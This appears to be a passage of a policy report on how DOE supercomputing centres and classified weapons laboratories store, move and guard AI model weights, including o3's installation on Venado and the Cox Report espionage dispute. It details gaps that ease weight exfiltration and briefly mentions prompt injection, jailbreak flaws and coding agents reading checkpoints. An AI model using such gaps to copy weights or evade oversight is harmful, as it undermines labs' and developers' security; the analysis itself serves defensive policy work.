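Oak Ridge's export-control staff first check whether the project will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data. If it will, OLCF's security team discusses protections with the principal investigator, the project's lead scientist. Otherwise the project gets the ordinary protections. A model trained on public data would normally get only these, however much it cost to train.

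The principal investigator and users are also responsible for knowing whether their work generates anything OLCF prohibits. The ban covers classified information and the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A general biology model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens would be a hard case, and its developers would probably have to spot the problem.

Next, the university signs a user agreement with UT-Battelle, Oak Ridge's contractor. Most users sign the non-proprietary kind. INCITE also allows proprietary work, for users who want to keep the resulting data private, but charges them the full cost of the computing.

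| | Non-proprietary agreement | Proprietary agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Users make their best efforts to publish the results in the open literature | Users may designate their results as proprietary, but still file project reports |
| Ownership | The user's institution may claim title to inventions, and the government keeps some rights | INCITE's public rules leave this to the agreement |
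| Confidentiality | Standard access controls, with no guarantee | The user and the facility work out suitable protection |

Neither column deals directly with weights. OLCF's summary of the non-proprietary terms covers publications and inventions, and a weights file is not obviously either. It seems the team could satisfy the agreement by publishing a paper about its model while keeping the weights private. INCITE states that proprietary software or input data does not by itself count as proprietary use, so a company could train on its own confidential data under the standard terms as long as it meant to publish the results.

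Members of the team then apply for accounts, which the principal investigator must approve. Foreign nationals go through a separate check. Each user logs in with a PIN and a one-time code generated by a small device that OLCF provides. Users have to reapply every year, and OLCF disables accounts idle for six months. The Argonne facility (ALCF) has similar rules. Its *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026) bans group accounts and shared tokens, and makes the principal investigator responsible for overseeing everyone on the project.

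The login is probably the strongest protection in the process. It keeps out someone who has only guessed or stolen a password, but it does much less against a team member or an intruder who takes over a logged-in member's computer.

### Where the checkpoint is stored

During training, the job periodically saves a checkpoint to Orion, the large shared file system attached to Frontier. The table shows how that file moves through the storage areas described in OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*.

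| Stage | Who can read the file | Who is responsible | Where copies can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | The user who runs it, and administrators | The user | Any directory the user can write to |
| Shared file system | One user, the project or every user, depending on the directory; administrators | The user sets access; the team makes backups | The archive, another directory or another institution |
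| Archive | The same choice of readers; administrators | The team | Tape, automatically; another institution |
| Transfer out | Whoever has access at the destination | The user who sends it | A university cluster or a laptop |
| After the project ends | The team, for a limited time; administrators | The team retrieves it; OLCF deletes what is left | Copies made earlier remain |

Orion gives each project three kinds of working directory. By default, only the user can open files in Member Work, only project members can open files in Project Work, and anyone on the system can read files in World Work. A researcher who saves a checkpoint in the wrong directory can share it with strangers without noticing. Files that arrive through Globus, the transfer service most researchers use, also lose their original permissions and become readable by everyone, although a closed directory still keeps outsiders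 from opening them.

Argonne leaves even more of the work of protecting data to the user. ALCF's *Data Policy* warns that everyone on the system can read a user's files by default, so researchers who want privacy have to check the settings. The facility does not encrypt stored data. It describes its network as open for research and states that it "cannot guarantee complete security for any data that resides here".

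At both centres, permissions do not restrict administrators with "root" privileges, the highest level of access. At Oak Ridge, this group includes authorised employees of outside suppliers. Argonne's administrators can copy any file or assume a user's identity on the system, and ALCF keeps no audit trail when somebody opens or moves data. ALCF says its staff do not look at project data unless the team asks for help, but without an audit trail it would be hard to show that someone had broken this rule. Argonne's users also accept that the facility may disclose their files to authorised officials of other agencies, "both domestic and foreign".

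Routine storage practices create extra copies of checkpoints. OLCF does not back up Orion, and it deletes files there that nobody has opened or changed for 90 days. A team that wants to keep a checkpoint will usually copy it to Kronos, the archive, which then makes a third copy on tape. At Argonne, the team has to move finished work to tape itself, and can ask for two tape copies of critical data in case one becomes corrupted.

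OLCF's documentation is inconsistent about who can read a project's shared folder on Kronos. One table lists a setting that shuts out everyone except project members, while another lists one that would normally let all users read the folder. Settings on the folders above it might still block non-members, but a team storing valuable files there would do well to check.

INCITE describes both centres' security as a "moderate baseline" under SP 800-53, a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue of protective measures with low, moderate and high baselines. For data centres that train the most advanced models, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends starting from the high baseline and adding strong access controls around checkpoint storage. It notes that existing standards do not cover checkpoints well enough. Its recommendations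 are for centres with a single owner and a single user, and would be difficult to apply to a machine that many institutions share, although sharing also gives more people a chance to reach the checkpoints.

### How long it takes to move a trillion-parameter model

The usual format for finished weights takes two bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters occupies 2 terabytes. A checkpoint for resuming training is much bigger because it also holds the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In a common set-up, the optimiser stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages for it, at four bytes each. With the original two bytes, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the same model.

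The transfer time in hours is:

bytes × 8 ÷ (bits per second × 3,600)

| File | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 terabytes | 0.44 hours (27 minutes) | 0.04 hours (under 3 minutes) |
| Weights and optimiser state | 14 terabytes | 3.1 hours | 0.31 hours (19 minutes) |

Real transfers are slower because they compete with other traffic and wait for disks. At half the stated speed, the full checkpoint would take only a little over six hours on the slower connection. Someone who only wants to run the model needs the 2 terabytes. AuroraGPT's 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which would transfer in about 11 seconds at 10 gigabits per second.

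RAND's point that large files make theft easier to notice is weaker here. Orion can hold 679 petabytes, about 340,000 times the size of our trillion-parameter model, and each project can keep 200 terabytes in the archive by default. Simulation scientists routinely move terabytes, so the amount of data alone would not look strange. To spot a theft, a security team would have to notice an odd destination or time of day.

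The facilities have also made such transfers easy. DOE runs its own research network, ESnet, to carry scientific data between laboratories and universities, and OLCF has dedicated computers tuned for sending files over long distances. The user logs in to Globus with a PIN and a one-time code, chooses a folder and a destination, starts the transfer, and gets an email when it is done. OLCF's instructions for ordinary projects include no step where someone else approves the transfer. At Argonne, Globus does not encrypt the data itself in transit unless the user selects encryption.

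Argonne also has a file system called Eagle, which is mainly for sharing data. Principal investigators can use it to give outside collaborators access through Globus. This suits datasets that a whole field wants to use, but it also lets them share an unreleased model with people outside the project team.

*AI Security and Safety*, DOE's guidance for its Genesis teams, instead recommends limiting outgoing connections to the destinations a task needs, and calls blocking the unexpected ones "one of the most effective controls against data exfiltration". It also warns teams to assume that a coding agent will read any file it can find. An agent that runs under a researcher's account could presumably find the checkpoints too. Limits on outgoing traffic would help, but unexpected destinations are hard to identify at a facility that sends data to hundreds of places, and a general speed cap would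 defeat the purpose of a research network.

### Deleting the file

When a project ends at Oak Ridge, its members can no longer use Frontier but have 30 days to log in and collect their data. OLCF keeps files in the archive and home directories for 90 days, after which it may delete them. Files on Orion remain subject to the usual purge. At Argonne, a project cannot add files after it ends, and its team loses access to the project directory after 180 days. ALCF keeps data archived on tape for two years before it becomes eligible for removal.

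These periods have more to do with disk space than with secrecy. OLCF says its retention policy exists to reclaim storage, and Argonne says it makes no backups because of the size of its disks. Only sensitive projects have a deadline for removing everything, which at Oak Ridge is 30 days after the project ends. After a user's account closes, OLCF may pass that user's files to others working on the same or a similar project.

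Deleting a checkpoint at the facility doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Both centres tell users to move their data elsewhere before it is deleted, as does NERSC, the DOE computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley. The team's university is then responsible for the checkpoint, under whatever rules it has. If the researchers also left a copy on a laptop or with a collaborator, the facility has no practical way to find it.

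### A gap in the rules

None of the user policies that Argonne and Oak Ridge publish appears to protect unreleased weights as a category of their own. The policies cover personal data, export-controlled information, proprietary data and several kinds of nuclear information, so weights are covered only if they fit one of those categories. OLCF's data management policy still describes a tape archive that the facility switched off in January 2025, so it may omit weights simply because it is out of date.

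The newer guidance for Genesis teams does cover weights, but as a risk in models that researchers download. Under it, researchers should treat a downloaded model as software that runs with their own permissions, check that nobody has altered the file, and prefer formats that cannot execute code when loaded. Livermore (LLNL) has rules on downloading models too. The lab tells staff to record where a model came from and under what licence, and notes that DOE forbids models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its equipment, including those with open weights.

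DOE's *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing* comes closest to a rule about outgoing model weights. Under this guidance, teams should put "pre-publication artifacts" in a repository with suitable access controls and review all digital objects before sharing them outside the collaboration. Elsewhere DOE counts models among a project's digital products, so an unreleased checkpoint should count as a pre-publication artifact. But teams decide which controls are suitable, and the guidance deals mainly with preserving files for later use. DOE's list of Genesis resources also includes a "Registry of governance", which may contain more specific requirements.

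Executive Order 14363 demands strict vetting of outside users, which makes this gap strange. Vetting determines who gets an account, but approved users at these facilities mostly decide for themselves what to do with a valuable file.

### The case for openness

The facilities have good reasons for working this way. The Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004 requires DOE to give researchers in industry, universities, national laboratories and other federal agencies access to its leadership systems through competition and merit review. Non-proprietary users have also promised to try to publish their results, so strict secrecy would often protect results that the team planned to release within a year or two.

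Sharing also benefits science. DOE encourages Genesis teams to release as much as they can so that other researchers can check the work and train new models on the data. Open weights let a laboratory keep one version of a model for years, so researchers can repeat old calculations with it. If every small surrogate model needed a security review before a colleague in another state could test it, researchers would lose time with no meaningful security gain for most of the files.

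For AuroraGPT and most scientific models, this argument seems right. It is weaker for a model that would be dangerous or very valuable before its release, or that its developers never intend to release. It also doesn't address tampering. OLCF does not guarantee that no one else can change a user's data, and everyone on a project can normally write to its shared directory.

Oak Ridge already has a more secure place to store a model checkpoint. Projects with health records or controlled military data can run on Frontier with a separate file system and no directory that all users can read. They have to register the network addresses that will exchange data with it, and if a user loosens the permissions on a home directory, the system resets them. INCITE invites applicants to discuss special security needs, so a team with a valuable model could ask for something similar, though the published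 rules don't require it to.

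## Classified supercomputers: how a model is brought in and what changes

Oak Ridge's protected file system is still part of an open-science centre. The weapons laboratories also run classified supercomputers, which have no connection to the internet and can be used only by people with clearances. In 2025 Los Alamos installed one of OpenAI's leading models on such a machine, so the model's weights are now on a computer that most OpenAI staff could not log in to.

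### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos inaugurated the machine, Venado, in April 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each join an ordinary processor to an AI accelerator, and 920 more that have only ordinary processors. For the first year, scientists used it for open research on materials, disease and the electricity grid. But the laboratory had planned other uses from the start, and Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) already mentions classified research.

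On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models on Venado. These reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The laboratory said it would move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI was to work with Microsoft on the installation. It had not settled on a model, and its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promises "o1 or another o-series model".

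OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026). OpenAI keeps o3's size secret, but even a trillion-parameter model takes up only 2 terabytes and fits on one portable drive, so carrying it by hand was practical. Hand delivery also kept the file off the internet. OpenAI presumably encrypted the drives, so a thief would still have needed the key, but neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has described any encryption.

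Sources differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Vox puts the move in August 2025. But NNSA (2025), in a statement dated 28 August, wrote that Venado was running the models "after moving to a classified network earlier this year", which suggests an earlier date. On 15 May, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) already quoted one of the laboratory's associate directors as saying that "this move happened quickly".

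The laboratory most likely began the move in the spring and had the model ready for classified work by August. Livermore's largest supercomputer, El Capitan, had a similar gap. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that staff spent six months on final preparations after moving it to the classified network, and that classified production work began in September 2025. Alternatively, Vox may have mistaken the date of NNSA's announcement for the date of the move.

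The difference slightly affects how secure the weights were. If Venado was still on an open network when the briefcases arrived, o3 may have spent up to three months with weaker protection than the armed escort suggests. Vox reports that scientists first used "the system", which could mean either Venado or OpenAI's software, for a wide range of research.

Scientists at all three weapons laboratories now query the model from their desktop computers, much as they would any chatbot. NNSA lists the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among its examples of the work. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

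Vox also calls the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests "training data" for AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has retrained o3 on them. A user can paste a classified passage into a question, or software can retrieve one, without changing the model's weights. The model also can't access all the data, since Grider showed Vox's reporter a tape library for data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network. If the laboratory did fine-tune o3 on weapons data, the new weights would probably contain Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not simply take the model back.

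### Other models on classified systems

Anthropic had a model in a classified setting before OpenAI did. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. NNSA's experts were trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model, whereas the laboratories use o3 as a research tool.

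According to Westlund (2026), in *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, Livermore staff can use an open-weight model on the lab's classified computers free of charge. They can also use commercial frontier models, with an allowance of $500 a year for each user, but only for controlled unclassified information. A Livermore scientist with a classified question can therefore use the local open-weight model or o3 on Venado. Open-weight models are much easier to bring in because the lab doesn't have to negotiate with an owner or guard the file in transit.

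The next deployments may not be on supercomputers. In June 2026 NNSA launched a cloud service with Amazon, the first it has authorised for Secret Restricted Data across the whole weapons complex (NNSA, 2026). The service is to connect the laboratories with the plants that make weapons, and to hold NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission. NNSA's announcement doesn't name any AI models on the service. Under the mission, NNSA has also asked companies what they could offer for "classified AI development and deployment". By Scientific American's count, seven of the mission's 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, so more models will probably follow.

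The labs are also adding new machines. Livermore's Lynx cluster entered production in June 2026 and will handle some classified work, although the lab's staff were still working out how to use AI on it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). Los Alamos is getting two larger machines, Mission and Vision. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but according to NNSA (2026), only a first server would arrive that summer for tests, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. One machine is for weapons research. The other is for less sensitive science, partly to make up for the open projects that Los Alamos cut off when it moved Venado.

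### How a classified system works

An official must authorise a classified computer before anyone can use it. Many people in the field still call this by its older name, accreditation. Under the government's Risk Management Framework, staff judge how much harm a breach could do, then choose and install protective measures to match. Assessors test the measures. A senior official reads the results and, if willing to accept the remaining risk, signs an authority to operate. Staff must keep monitoring the system afterwards, and a major change can require a new decision.

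Obtaining the authority to operate a system is slow. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing* describes how a team replaced an unclassified research network, obtained the authority to operate it and moved more than 450 devices to it in seven months, a process that typically takes 18 to 24 months.

The framework also predates current AI. Lee's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* recounts a panel at a 2026 conference for the laboratories' computing staff. Panelists worried that the standard checklists don't cover prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) or a model whose behaviour shifts as it retrains. A laboratory could meet every listed requirement and still have little idea what its model might do.

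**Separation by level.** A laboratory keeps information of different sensitivity on different networks. Livermore has three zones for its large computers: one for collaboration with outsiders, a restricted but unclassified one, and a classified one. Classified computers are connected to each other, so the term "air gap" can mislead. Livermore hosts the main data centre for a classified computing hub that serves the whole weapons complex, and people at three laboratories in two states can use Venado. The air gap separates this entire network from others, and an insider at one site may be able to reach a machine at another.

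File permissions enforce need to know for documents, but a laboratory can't set them on part of a model's weights file. If it fine-tunes a model on a warhead drawing, a chemist who may use the model but not open the drawing can get around the restriction by asking the model about it.

The panel that Lee describes favoured a three-layer design. The original data stay in a vault that no AI system can open. A second layer checks what the user is entitled to see and passes only that material to the model, which is the third layer. This keeps secrets out of the model's weights, but it depends on every document having an accurate label, and the classified archives contain decades of papers with inconsistent labels or none. Los Alamos National Laboratory is using language models to summarise and index its own weapons documents, having calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue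 eight decades of them.

Nobody can download anything to a machine behind an air gap, so every update, dataset and model has to come in by a controlled route. Typically, someone scans the file for malicious code on an unclassified computer and checks its digital fingerprint against the one from the supplier. An authorised person then carries it on a disc or drive to a transfer station, loads it and records the transfer. Some sites instead use a data diode, which has a transmitter on the open side and only a receiver on the classified side, so data cannot physically flow back.

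These checks work fairly well for ordinary software. With a model, they can show that the weights are the ones OpenAI sent, but they can't rule out hidden flaws, so the laboratory has to trust that there are none.

**Why the drives rarely leave.** Laboratories limit who may use removable drives, keep an inventory of the classified ones and often block unused ports on computers. Once someone connects a writable drive to a classified computer, the laboratory generally treats the drive as classified too, whatever was on it before. The computer could have written classified information to the drive's unused space, and proving that it did not would cost more than the drive is worth. A reviewer has to examine exactly what information is being taken out, and it usually leaves on a new disc. OpenAI's drives have therefore probably stayed at Los Alamos or been shredded, unless the staff read them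 through a device that blocks writing.

The rules are meant to protect nuclear secrets, but they also protect a company's model weights. They work only if people with access obey them. In the 1990s, a Los Alamos scientist broke them by moving weapons files from the classified part of the computer network to the open part.

### What the developer gives up

OpenAI and Los Alamos haven't published their contract, but much of what the company loses follows from the closed network.

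| | On the company's own servers | On a classified laboratory machine |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The company can change the model whenever it likes | Someone has to carry in a new file |
| Monitoring for misuse | The company can watch requests and block users | Only the laboratory can |
| Logs | The company keeps them | They may contain Restricted Data, so only cleared people who need them can read them |
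| Ending access | The company closes an account | The laboratory has to delete the weights |

If OpenAI discovers a phrase that makes o3 ignore its safety training, it can correct its public service within hours, but the copy on Venado keeps the flaw until somebody delivers a new version. It isn't public whether Los Alamos has replaced o3. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) refers only to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. The delay at least gives scientists a version that doesn't change while they work with it, as open weights do.

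The loss of logs may matter more, because a developer learns how its models fail by seeing what people ask and what they get back. If o3 gives a confident but wrong answer about how plutonium ages, the people who notice may be unable to send the example to OpenAI. The company could get security clearances for some employees, but they could not discuss what they saw with most of their colleagues.

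OpenAI also has to trust Los Alamos not to make extra copies, to keep the number of administrators small, to alter the model only as agreed, and to delete it at the end. Most importantly, it has to trust the laboratory to report a theft. An investigation at a weapons laboratory might be classified, so the company could get an incomplete account of the theft.

### Running a model is not training one

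Los Alamos needs only the finished model file and enough processors to run o3. Training a model of that kind would occupy most of a large machine for weeks or months and produce many checkpoints. Venado's success in running o3 is therefore little evidence that a classified centre could train a similar model.

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of anyone training a large model from scratch on a classified DOE machine. None of the best-known candidates fits that description.

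During Venado's first year, when it was used for unclassified work, Los Alamos trained a model with 3 billion parameters on it to predict how materials break. The model covers steel, aluminium, tungsten, shale and a type of high explosive, and the laboratory considers it useful for weapons work.

The three weapons laboratories have also trained a language model together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) calls it Chandler, after a city in Arizona roughly midway between them. They wanted it to learn from data that each laboratory has trouble sharing with the other two, so they used federated learning, in which the data stay put and the weights travel. Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own data for one round. Software then collects the three sets of weights and averages them, which in the simplest version means:

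new weights = (Sandia's weights + Los Alamos's weights + Livermore's weights) ÷ 3

Each laboratory receives the new weights and starts another round. Each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 140 gigabytes, which would take under two minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second.

Chandler is a prototype built from versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Carlson, 2026, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*). The project seems not to have used classified data, since an NNSA official, Si Hammond, told Sandia Lab News that the agency "is going to need" a lasting capability to train on its classified datasets. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the hope is to shorten the modernisation of nuclear weapons, which takes more than a decade.

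Federated learning can leak secrets because the weights carry traces of the training data, and the researchers are still working on how to stop the model from memorising it. Three laboratories also hold the full model at every round, so a thief can steal it from whichever has the weakest security. The laboratories needed a memorandum of understanding before they could exchange weights, and Lee's panel found no settled answer on who owns a model trained on several laboratories' classified data.

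El Capitan is the classified machine best suited to a large training run. Brad Wallin, who manages Livermore's nuclear weapons programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that the laboratory hadn't bought it for AI and was "just jumping into" such uses. Livermore and Sandia researchers have tested how well training software scales on it, which is far less than producing a finished model.

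None of this rules out a secret project. The laboratories have surely trained small models on classified simulations, and they wouldn't have to announce a large one. Still, NNSA has publicised its other steps with AI, and its officials describe large-scale classified training as a future step.

### Where the government could train a model

The classified machines are large enough. The table assumes, as before, a 90-day run at 30% utilisation, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each AI chip in Venado and El Capitan.

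| Machine | Network | AI chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Classified | 2,560 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| El Capitan | Classified | about 44,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Aurora | Open | 63,744 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Solstice (planned) | Open | 100,000 | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |

El Capitan nearly matches Aurora, and even Venado could repeat the training of Arcee's Trinity Large in about 20 days. But El Capitan lacks spare time. Livermore says it can run 3,000 standard three-dimensional weapons simulations a day, or 170 detailed ones, so a 90-day training run on the whole machine would displace 270,000 of the standard ones. On an open machine, the run would displace research by scientists who had competed for computing time. That is also a real loss, but perhaps an easier one to justify to military leaders.

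Size is only one consideration. The middle column below covers a restricted enclave, an unclassified system with tighter limits on users and connections than an open-science machine.

| | Open-science machine | Restricted unclassified enclave | Classified machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machine | Aurora now; Solstice later | Whatever part of an open or laboratory machine DOE sets aside | El Capitan |
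| Data | Public and shareable data | Also proprietary, export-controlled and other sensitive data | All of these, plus classified data |
| Who can work there | Approved researchers, including many foreigners | Vetted staff and selected partners | Cleared people with a need to know |
| Software updates | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Often weeks or months |
| Publication | Expected | Possible after review | Difficult, even for unclassified results |
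| Exposure to theft | Remote intruders and any project member | Fewer users and connections, but still some | Mainly insiders and compromised deliveries |

(The times for updates are rough guesses, and practice varies between laboratories.)

**The case for open machines** is mostly that more people can work on them. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational science at Los Alamos, told Vox that in AI, for the first time on such a scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". A laboratory that wants to train a leading model therefore needs outside help, and many of the people who know how to do it have no clearance. Foreign citizens normally can't get one. Training software also changes constantly, and a team that waits weeks for each new version will waste expensive processor time. There is also little point in hiding the finished model if DOE plans to publish its weights, as with Genesis-Science-1.

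**The case for classified machines** is strongest when the data are secret, because the law requires them. They may also be worth using for a model trained entirely on public data, if it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The laboratories already have the guards, cleared staff and closed network, which a company would need years to build. A foreign intelligence service can break into a university's computers from abroad, but to reach a classified machine it would have to recruit an insider or tamper with something being brought into the laboratory.

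Software behind an air gap can still have vulnerabilities. An American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found some in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test, but cautioned that finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Neither said that DOE's systems were among those tested. An outsider would have to cross the air gap to exploit such flaws, but an insider would not, and slow updates leave known flaws open for longer.

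**The restricted enclave** would suit a valuable model that contains no secrets, a kind the classification rules neglect. The laboratories already have the components. Oak Ridge has a protected area on Frontier, and Livermore has a restricted zone. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate copy of ChatGPT that Sandia built in its own section of Microsoft's cloud so that employees could ask it sensitive but unclassified questions, although that system runs a model but does not train one. For training, DOE could let in vetted specialists without clearances, block all but a few outgoing connections, and require a second person to approve any copy of a checkpoint. A determined state could still attack the enclave remotely, and many harmless pieces of data could also reveal something classified once combined in one model.

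The rules on moving files are a reason to do the first stage of training in the enclave. Staff can move a model from an unclassified machine to a classified one in a day or two. To bring one out, they would need a reviewer to certify that it reveals nothing secret, and no reviewer can check a trillion weights for that. If DOE trained a general model from scratch on El Capitan with weapons data, scientists without clearances might never be able to use it. DOE could instead train the general model in an enclave and fine-tune a copy behind the air gap, which would give it both an unclassified and a classified version. But the unclassified version would stay in the enclave, which is less protected. If a model's general abilities are themselves dangerous, DOE would do better to accept the delays and train it on a classified machine from the start.

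## The 1999 findings on Chinese espionage and the dispute over them

Someone with a clearance can pass on what they know even if a closed network keeps remote intruders out of classified computers. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee concluded that China had been getting nuclear secrets from the laboratories for about twenty years. Most officials who read the intelligence agreed that China had obtained some information, but they disagreed about how much it had, where it had come from and whether it had improved Chinese weapons.

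### The Cox Report

The House created the committee in June 1998, originally to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Christopher Cox, a Republican, chaired it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), the members turned to nuclear weapons after Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, pointed to a problem in that area in October, and they took testimony on the subject on only two days. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved a classified report at the end of December. The public version, the Cox Report, appeared on 25 May 1999.

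The Cox Report accused China of having "stolen" classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads (hydrogen bombs). Five of these were on long-range missiles at the time: the W-62, W-76, W-78, W-87 and W-88. The other two, the W-56 and W-70, had left service. The W-88 caused the most alarm because it was the newest and was compact enough for a submarine's Trident missile to carry several. One version of the W-70 was a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation.

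The members were much less specific about what China had learned. They said it had design information on the W-88 and W-70 warheads, but for the others they mentioned only technical or classified information. They added that China had secrets about reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere, and that it "may" also have blueprints and weapons codes, the programs that simulate a nuclear explosion.

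The Cox Report named Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge as the main targets. It said China had been collecting information from them since the late 1970s by using spies, reading American publications, and questioning scientists at meetings and on visits. It judged that this was "almost certainly" still going on.

The Cox Report's boldest claim was that the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own" and had let it advance from 1950s weapons to modern ones in a handful of years. But the report conceded that it was hard to tell how much the losses had sped up Chinese work, "because so much is unknown".

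### The tests and the walk-in document

The suspicion began with nuclear tests that China carried out between 1992 and 1996, apparently to develop warheads that were smaller and lighter for their explosive power. Missiles carried by trucks or submarines need such warheads. Some American analysts doubted that China could have made this progress alone. The Cox committee pointed out that China had carried out only 45 tests in more than thirty years, while the United States had carried out about 1,030.

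The number of tests a country has run is weak evidence of theft, because a country that starts later can read what others have published and already knows that a compact warhead is possible.

Better evidence came in 1995, when an unsolicited informant, or "walk-in," outside China gave the CIA a Chinese document marked secret. The document dated from 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006), and described the W-88 and several other American warheads. In the committee's view, the document "definitely confirmed" that China had stolen American designs.

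The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, although spy services don't usually reveal their successes. The Congressional Research Service lists some possible explanations, none of which has been established. China may have wanted to make its nuclear weapons look more formidable, to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or to make Americans so suspicious of Chinese students that the students would go home. It may also have made a mistake.

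The panel that wrote the verdict about "security of secrets at its worst" (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999) also reviewed the document. It had serious questions about when and why the document was written, but no doubt that some of the contents were genuine and still highly sensitive. The panel counted seven American warheads in the document, where the Cox committee had counted six.

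### What the critics disputed

John Spratt, one of the four Democrats on the committee, voted for the report but issued a long statement on the day it became public. According to the Congressional Research Service, he called it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets had put China's design information on a par with America's. He also noted that, by the committee's own findings, Chinese rockets might have become more reliable but had not gained "range, payload, or accuracy". Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, treat Spratt's statement as effectively a dissent. They attribute the unanimous vote to the Democratic leadership's decision to keep the subject out of the coming election campaigns.

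The intelligence agencies had meanwhile made a damage assessment, as the Cox committee had recommended. A team from the CIA, the FBI, DOE, the weapons laboratories and several other agencies wrote it, and the director of central intelligence presented it on 21 April 1999. Because some people suspected that the Clinton administration, which wanted good relations with China, would soften the result, a separate panel under David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, checked the work and agreed with it.

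The team concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its programme, because China could concentrate on promising designs and avoid dead ends. It had at least basic design information on several modern reentry vehicles, including the one for the W-88, and had learned about features of the neutron bomb.

The team was more cautious than the Cox committee about everything else. It did not know whether China had any blueprints. It thought China had more likely used American information to guide its own designs than to copy a warhead. It could not separate the contribution of spying from that of publications, declassified documents, foreign scientists and China's own research. It saw no sign that China had yet deployed a new nuclear weapon as a result of spying.

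The Stanford critique by Johnston and colleagues came out in December. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had run Stanford's linear accelerator, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. He complained that the Cox committee gave readers no way to judge what the alleged thefts were worth. Readers would need to know how much of the information was already public and how much China had worked out for itself. The committee had also given details on only two of the seven warheads.

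He and his co-authors also found plain mistakes. The committee wrote that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, although the country had deployed three types. Three computer codes that China had supposedly acquired were standard programs for reactor engineers, available worldwide.

Panofsky also argued that even if the losses were real, they would make little military difference. China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, which had thousands of warheads to fire back. Smaller warheads would let China put more of its missiles on trucks, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, and a country that does not fear losing its missiles has less reason to fire them early in a crisis. He thought that no country would rely on a new type of warhead without testing it, and in 1996 China had signed a treaty banning tests. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los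 Alamos, had similarly argued that no responsible designer would trust a weapon based on stolen codes, since they would be incomplete and might contain deliberate errors.

The argument about testing is flawed because the walk-in document dates from 1988 and testing continued until 1996, so China had eight years to try out designs that drew on American information. Panofsky accepted that China had tested a device that might work on similar principles to the W-88, but he saw no published evidence that the idea came from the United States.

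Nicholas Rostow, who had been the Cox committee's deputy staff director, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. That may explain the missing evidence, but it also means that outsiders have to take the findings on trust. The critics had some stake in the dispute too, since their editor, Michael May, was a former director of Livermore and one of the four authors still worked there.

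The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board panel is the most useful source because its members read a large amount of classified material and did not work for the laboratories. They agreed with the April damage assessment. They rejected the view that China had obtained very little and could do little with it, and also the view that China had nearly duplicated the W-88.

Some evidence also suggests that China made progress on its own. Danny Stillman, a retired Los Alamos scientist, had met Chinese weapons scientists on exchange visits in the 1990s and had to sue the government for permission to publish his book about their programme. According to the Congressional Research Service, they told Stillman that they had started work on small warheads in the 1970s and that a lack of supercomputers had held them back until a test in September 1992. The scientists had reason to want the credit,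 and an early start does not rule out the later use of stolen information. But if they were telling the truth, China was already working towards small warheads when most of the alleged thefts took place.

The table separates three claims that the public argument often ran together.

| | China obtained classified warhead information | The information came from a DOE laboratory | The information changed Chinese weapons |
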